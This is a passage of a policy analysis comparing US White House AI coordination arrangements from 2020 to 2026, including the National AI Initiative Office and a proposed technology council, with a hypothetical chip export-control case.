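| Arrangement | Who led it | Subject | Vice President's part | Main task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHIPS Implementation Steering Council, from August 2022 | The National Security Advisor and the directors of the NEC and OSTP, jointly | Computer chips | None | Carrying out the subsidy law of 2022 |
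| White House AI Council, October 2023 to January 2025 | The deputy chief of staff for policy | AI | The Vice President's chief of staff was a member | Carrying out Biden's executive order on AI |
| Action plan team, 2025 | The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor | AI | None | Writing one action plan |
| Chief of staff's coordination, 2026 | Susie Wiles | AI | None as leader | Directing the agencies' work |
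| Super Intelligence Force, from October 2026 | The Director of National Intelligence | AI | Member | Coordination and a report within 120 days |

The post of deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology resembled an option that the commissioners had considered in October 2020 and rejected as insufficient. Biden's chips council fit their diagnosis better because it put the heads of the security, economic and science staffs in charge together, as the Commission had wanted for microelectronics in March 2020. But it covered only one industry, and its three leaders were equals with only the President above them.

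Biden created the White House AI Council in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Most of the officials on the Commission's list had seats, along with departments such as Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services. Its chair, Bruce Reed, an Assistant to the President, convened it in January 2024 to hear agencies report on the tasks the order had set for the first 90 days. The AI Council had the broad membership of the Commission's proposed Council and a leader of the right rank, and it could check agencies' work against specific deadlines. It did not have the proposed Council's range of technologies, its yearly strategy, or the Vice President as chair. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the AI Council. The Commission's Council could have ended the same way, because it too would have depended on an executive order.

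Three days later Trump told Michael Kratsios, his Assistant for Science and Technology, to write an AI action plan with David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor. They were to consult the economic and domestic policy advisers and OMB. This group included most of the White House offices on the Commission's list, but its task was a single document, which the White House published in July 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who shaped the plan, was to leave at the end of June 2026, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

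Trump had replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security earlier that month, on 5 June according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives most of the work to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Kratsios's office and OMB were to plan together for secure computing facilities. The science adviser, the National Security Advisor, OMB and the National Cyber Director were to review a joint strategy on AI risks before publication.

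Such reviews make several White House offices look at the same document, as the Council would have done. But the memorandum created no council and covered only national security. Biden addressed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the Vice President and the Commerce Secretary, among others, but Trump did not address his version to either of them.

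The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in practice ran AI policy for about eight months in 2026 and directed the departments and agencies involved, and calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler". If this is right, it counts against the commissioners' claim that few cabinet secretaries would accept decisions from an Assistant to the President, because Wiles had that rank and did not need a council or the Vice President. But a chief of staff is an unusual Assistant, since cabinet secretaries normally need the chief of staff's help to reach the President.

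Trump still wanted a separate group. In September 2026 he called for an "AI Force", and officials and executives began competing to become AI "czar", as Curi (2026) reported in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*. Eight days later it was unclear whether the appointment was a White House priority, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

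The Force is to coordinate the federal effort on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). It reports to the President and the chief of staff. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as leading it with Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

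Of these six people, only Vance and Bessent hold offices that the Commission named for seats on its Council. Vance outranks Clayton but does not lead the Force, so it includes the Vice President but lacks the clear hierarchy the commissioners wanted. Clayton must also run the intelligence agencies, and he has no authority over export licenses or the research budget. The October 2020 proposal had warned that an ad hoc czar would not solve the problem. The chief of staff and the Director of National Intelligence, the two officials the commissioners dropped from their list in March 2021, led AI coordination in 2026.

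The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibilities, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), which quotes The Wall Street Journal. The report is therefore due around the end of January 2027. The National Technology Strategy, by contrast, would have come out every year and covered other technologies too.

On 6 November Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller, as reported in LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026). The Information reported that the White House had to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy after the staff changes. A council with its own staff might have made the handover easier, although a new chief of staff could have ignored the council too.

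## The National AI Initiative Office by statute, compared with the proposed Council

The Council never got further than a draft order and two attempts in Congress. The Initiative Office had already been in law for two months when the Commission published its final report. The House Science Committee led the work on the Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. President Trump vetoed the defense act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The office was to support federal AI research, a much smaller role than the Commission wanted for the Council.

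### What Congress created

Under the Initiative Act, the President must run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which is a program involving many agencies. The U.S. Code gives it four purposes:

1. to keep the United States in the lead in AI research and development
2. to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, in government and in private companies
3. to prepare the workforce for AI in all parts of the economy
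4. to coordinate AI research and demonstration projects among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so that each informs the work of the others

The President carries out the Initiative through the Initiative Office, the Interagency Committee and the heads of agencies. Their activities include research grants, access to data and computing power, education from kindergarten onward, a network of research institutes, and joint research with allies. Congress did not include export controls, investment screening or subsidies for industry among them.

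The director of OSTP must "establish or designate" the Initiative Office and appoint its director, so OSTP can give the title to a team it already has. The Senate does not vote on the appointment, and Congress did not specify a rank for the post. Congress required "sufficient staff" but gave no number, and it allowed the office to borrow people from the agencies. Each year OSTP must send Congress an estimate of the money needed, with a summary of what each agency will contribute. This is a cheap way to run a coordinating office, but it makes the office dependent on the agencies it helps coordinate.

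The director of the Initiative Office has four duties:

- to give technical and administrative support to the Interagency Committee and to an advisory committee of outside experts
- to act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits, state governments and others
- to conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organizations
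- to help agencies across the government use the technologies, practices and expertise that come out of the Initiative

None of these duties gives the director power over another agency's decisions. Congress also explicitly barred the Initiative from affecting intelligence sources and methods, and barred anyone working under it from directing or interfering with an intelligence operation or changing the classification of intelligence information. The intelligence agencies can still share research plans with the civilian agencies, as the fourth purpose requires, but they decide how much to share.

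The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031. The clause that ends it does not mention the Initiative Office, but the office's duties all relate to the Initiative, so it would have no statutory duties after that date.

### Who writes the plan and proposes the budget

The Interagency Committee, which the Initiative Office only supports, does the work most like the Council's. OSTP's director sets up the committee through the National Science and Technology Council and co-chairs it with a representative of the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, in yearly rotation. Other agencies join if their heads and OSTP's director agree.

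The committee had two years to write a strategic plan for AI, which it must update at least every three years. The plan must set goals, priorities and measures of progress for research (including research on safety, ethics and bias), data sets, computing facilities and training. Each year, the committee must also propose to OMB a coordinated budget for the Initiative, intended to keep the balance of funding in line with the plan.

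The U.S. Code requires the committee to report to 15 committees of Congress within 90 days of the President's budget request. The report must break down spending for six departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. This addresses the Commission's complaint in March 2020 that such figures came too late.

The Initiative Office may influence all of this as the committee's support staff. The Commission thought that whoever drafts the options has power, and a capable director could draft much of the plan. But the director would work for the committee's co-chairs, and OMB does not have to accept the committee's budget.

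### The launch, the vacancy and the office's present status

OSTP set up the Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office. The White House called it the "central hub for Federal coordination and collaboration" in AI research and policymaking, and said it would oversee and implement the national AI strategy. This was much more than Congress had written into the law. The office's duty to act as a point of contact could reasonably make it a hub for information, but the statute gives it no authority to oversee a strategy.

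Much of the Initiative Act wrote existing arrangements into law. The Interagency Committee was an expanded version of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the White House had created in 2018. The administration was already updating the research plan and counting AI research spending across agencies.

The office's first director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who was also deputy US chief technology officer. She stayed on under President Biden and left in August 2022. The Select Committee published an updated research plan in May 2023, about five months after the statutory deadline.

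The National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts appointed by the Commerce Secretary, started work well after the office did. It first met in May 2022, according to NAIAC (2023). Its 26 members were to advise the President and the Initiative Office on subjects including competitiveness, the management of the Initiative and progress toward artificial general intelligence. In their first report, they urged the White House to fill the vacant posts of director of the Initiative Office and chief technology officer, as MeriTalk reported. They also found "a lack of clarity" about who was leading the government's work on AI. The law had created a permanent point of contact for such questions, but it could not ensure that the White House would fill the post quickly. In a draft report for the new Trump administration in January 2025, NAIAC (2025) again made recommendations on coordination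 among agencies.

The law still requires an Initiative Office, but there is little sign that the office has an independent role. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models, industry's main government contact for AI testing and research. This role overlaps with the Initiative Office's second duty. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation asked for public comments on the next strategic plan for AI research, and Trump's action plan that July made OSTP responsible for publishing it.

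Both developments appear in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the background paper for a hearing on 14 January 2026. In its summary of the Initiative Act, the committee credited OSTP with coordinating the Initiative and did not mention the Initiative Office. Because the office is part of OSTP, this is weak evidence that the office is inactive, but it suggests that even the committee behind the law sees coordination as OSTP's work.

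### Reauthorization in 2026

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, was the only witness at the January hearing, which was partly meant to help the committee reauthorize the Initiative Act. On 25 June the committee approved ten bills on AI and data centers. One of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the bill a week earlier as an amendment to the Initiative Act, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026).

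The House Science Committee recorded a 29–0 vote to approve Obernolte's bill. Members added work on standards for AI agents, explaining how AI systems reach their results, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. Obernolte proposed raising the center's authorized funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. The committee put off changes to funding levels, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

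By the same margin, the committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the National AI Research Resource that the Commission had wanted since 2020. The committee's summaries of the ten bills do not mention the Initiative Office or the Initiative's end date. If Congress passes Obernolte's bill without changing either, the Initiative Act will have a second organization with a clearer technical job, in the Commerce Department rather than the White House.

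### What the final report says about the Initiative Office

The summary of the final report's Chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, covers the White House bodies involved in technology policy: the NSC, OSTP and its National Science and Technology Council, the NEC, the Domestic Policy Council and OMB. It does not name the Initiative Office. The commissioners wrote that the government needed "a center of power" that could bring economic, security and science policy together, and added, "We have no such organization today."

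The commissioners knew about the new law, however. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the blueprint for Chapter 11, welcomes the Initiative Act as a structure for "a more strategic approach" to AI and describes the new entity in OSTP. The commissioners name the Initiative Office in the endnotes, but in the main text they usually give tasks to "the National AI Initiative" without specifying whether the office, the Interagency Committee or someone else would do them.

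Several of these tasks were large. The commissioners wanted yearly federal spending on non-defense AI research to rise from about $1 billion to $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. The Initiative was to coordinate the increase, spread it over several agencies and direct it to important areas that companies might neglect, such as methods for testing AI systems. It was also to do the following:

- align a network of research institutes, which the commissioners wanted to triple in size, with national research priorities
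- coordinate spending on facilities for testing AI through the yearly budget process
- arrange for privacy and cybersecurity researchers to work in agencies and help them release data safely
- coordinate a proposed Energy Department program to build scientific data sets, at $25 million a year for five years

The Interagency Committee had the legal authority to propose budgets for such work, and the Initiative Office could have handled much of the daily business. But the commissioners overstated the office's powers in their endnotes. They wrote that the office oversaw the Interagency Committee, but its duty is to support the committee. They also quoted a version of the office's duties that included promoting early adoption of new technology by industry and start-ups. The U.S. Code limits that duty to federal agencies.

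The commissioners wanted the Initiative to pick ambitious scientific and social problems for federal AI research and to set priorities together with national security researchers. The Council was to inform the choice by helping to identify research that could bring a strategic advantage. They proposed a similar arrangement for a National Technology Foundation, an agency that would eventually have a budget of $20 billion a year. Its board would take account of the National Technology Strategy and coordinate with the Council when necessary.

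The two chapters are therefore consistent. The commissioners expected the Initiative to manage AI research and the Council to decide how research fitted with trade and security. They could have explained this in Chapter 9, where a reader might reasonably ask why the White House office Congress had just created was not enough.

### The two bodies side by side

The Interagency Committee has its own column in the table because Congress assigned it some functions that people often attribute to the Initiative Office. The Council's column follows the Commission's draft executive order of March 2021.

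| | Proposed Council | Initiative Office | Interagency Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Executive order, never signed | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Head and rank | The Vice President; an Assistant to the President leads the staff | A director whom OSTP's director appoints; no set rank | OSTP's director and an agency representative, as co-chairs |
| Members | 16 named officials, mostly cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff | None; a staff, partly on loan from agencies | Representatives of agencies |
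| Technologies | All critical and emerging technologies | AI | AI |
| Policy tools | Recommendations on research, incentives, export controls, investment screening, talent and alliances | Staff support, information and outreach | Coordination of research, education and training |
| Strategy | A National Technology Strategy every year | Supports the committee's work | A strategic plan for AI, with an update at least every three years |
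| Budget role | "Synchronize" budgets in consultation with OMB | None of its own | Proposes a coordinated AI budget to OMB and reports spending to Congress |
| Security matters | Within its remit, in coordination with the NSC | No authority over intelligence | Coordinates research with defense and intelligence agencies; no authority over intelligence |
| Duration | No end date, but any President could end it | Until the Initiative ends on 1 January 2031 | Until the Initiative ends on 1 January 2031 |

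The proposed Council would have ranked higher than the Interagency Committee and had a much broader remit. The committee's budget procedure is more definite, because the law requires it to send OMB a written proposal with figures every year, while the Council's draft order contained no such requirement. OMB could disregard either body.

The bodies overlapped on AI research priorities, training and work with allies, but could have divided this work without much difficulty. The Interagency Committee could have supplied the AI research chapter of the National Technology Strategy, with the Initiative Office collecting the information. The Council could then have compared AI with quantum computing or biotechnology and weighed research spending against export controls. OSTP's director was the natural link, but a director who was not also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology would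 have needed the Vice President's invitation to join the Council. The Commerce and Energy secretaries, who would have had seats on the Council, could also have represented the committee's work.

The Council and the Interagency Committee could also have conflicted. The Council was to write a new strategy every year, while the committee could keep the same plan for three years. If the Council had decided to move money from AI to another field, the law would still have required the committee to plan for AI and propose a balanced budget for it. The President could have told both what to request, but could not have canceled the committee's duties by executive order.

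The statute's main advantage is that a new President cannot revoke it. Biden's White House AI Council ended when Trump revoked the executive order that created it, but the legal duty to have an Initiative Office survived two changes of administration. In the statute, Congress also required regular spending figures and authorized money for AI research at four agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. A President can promise Congress reports in an executive order, but the next President can stop sending them, and no order can authorize new spending.

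These protections do not ensure that the office has influence. An administration can comply with the law by giving a small team at OSTP the title of Initiative Office, and can leave the director's post vacant for months. A statute for the Council would have had the same limitation, because Congress could not have made the President listen to the Council, even if it had made the Vice President the chair.

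### An illustration: restricting a chip sale

A hypothetical case shows the difference. Suppose the Commerce Department wants to refuse most licenses to sell a new American AI chip to China. The Defense Department supports the rule because the Chinese military could use the chip. The chipmaker expects to lose $5 billion a year in sales. It spends a fifth of its revenue on research, so its research budget could fall by $1 billion a year.

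In its blueprint on technology protection, NSCAI (2021) warned that broad controls on general-purpose chips would probably do substantial damage to the American chip industry and could leave the country less competitive overall. As in 2019, the commissioners preferred joint controls with allies on the most advanced chipmaking equipment. They also proposed barring sales of high-end AI chips for mass surveillance and requiring companies to report sales of these chips to China.

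If the Council existed, it would first have to agree with the NSC on who should handle the case. If the Council took it up, the Vice President could put it on the agenda and ask Commerce, Defense, the Treasury and the economic and science advisers for their assessments. The Council's staff might then draft four options:

1. the rule as Commerce proposed it
2. a ban on sales for mass surveillance, with reports on all other sales to China
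3. no new rule on the chip, but joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment
4. the proposed rule, with $1 billion a year in federal money for chip research

The Council would recommend one of these options to the President. If the President chose the fourth, Commerce would issue the rule, OMB would add the money to the budget request, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. The Council could make sure the President saw the cost to research before approving the rule, but it could not guarantee the money.

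The proposed Council also would not decide which technologies were subject to export control. A 2018 law requires the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies for control, and the commissioners wanted this list to be narrower than the one in the National Technology Strategy. By March 2021 Commerce had not identified any, a delay the commissioners called "unacceptable".

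The Initiative Office could do much less. Its director could ask the chipmaker and university laboratories how the rule would affect AI research, and pass the answers to OSTP's director. OSTP's director could raise the matter with the National Security Advisor, and would have a better chance of success as an Assistant to the President. The Interagency Committee could give AI hardware research higher priority in its plan and more money in its next proposal to OMB. Neither the office nor the committee would have a say in the export license or any formal reason to consider the company's lost revenue.

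If both bodies existed, the Initiative Office could tell the Council which research was most at risk, and the Interagency Committee could prepare the budget proposal to replace that research. The export rule could take effect within weeks, but new research money would not be available until the next budget.
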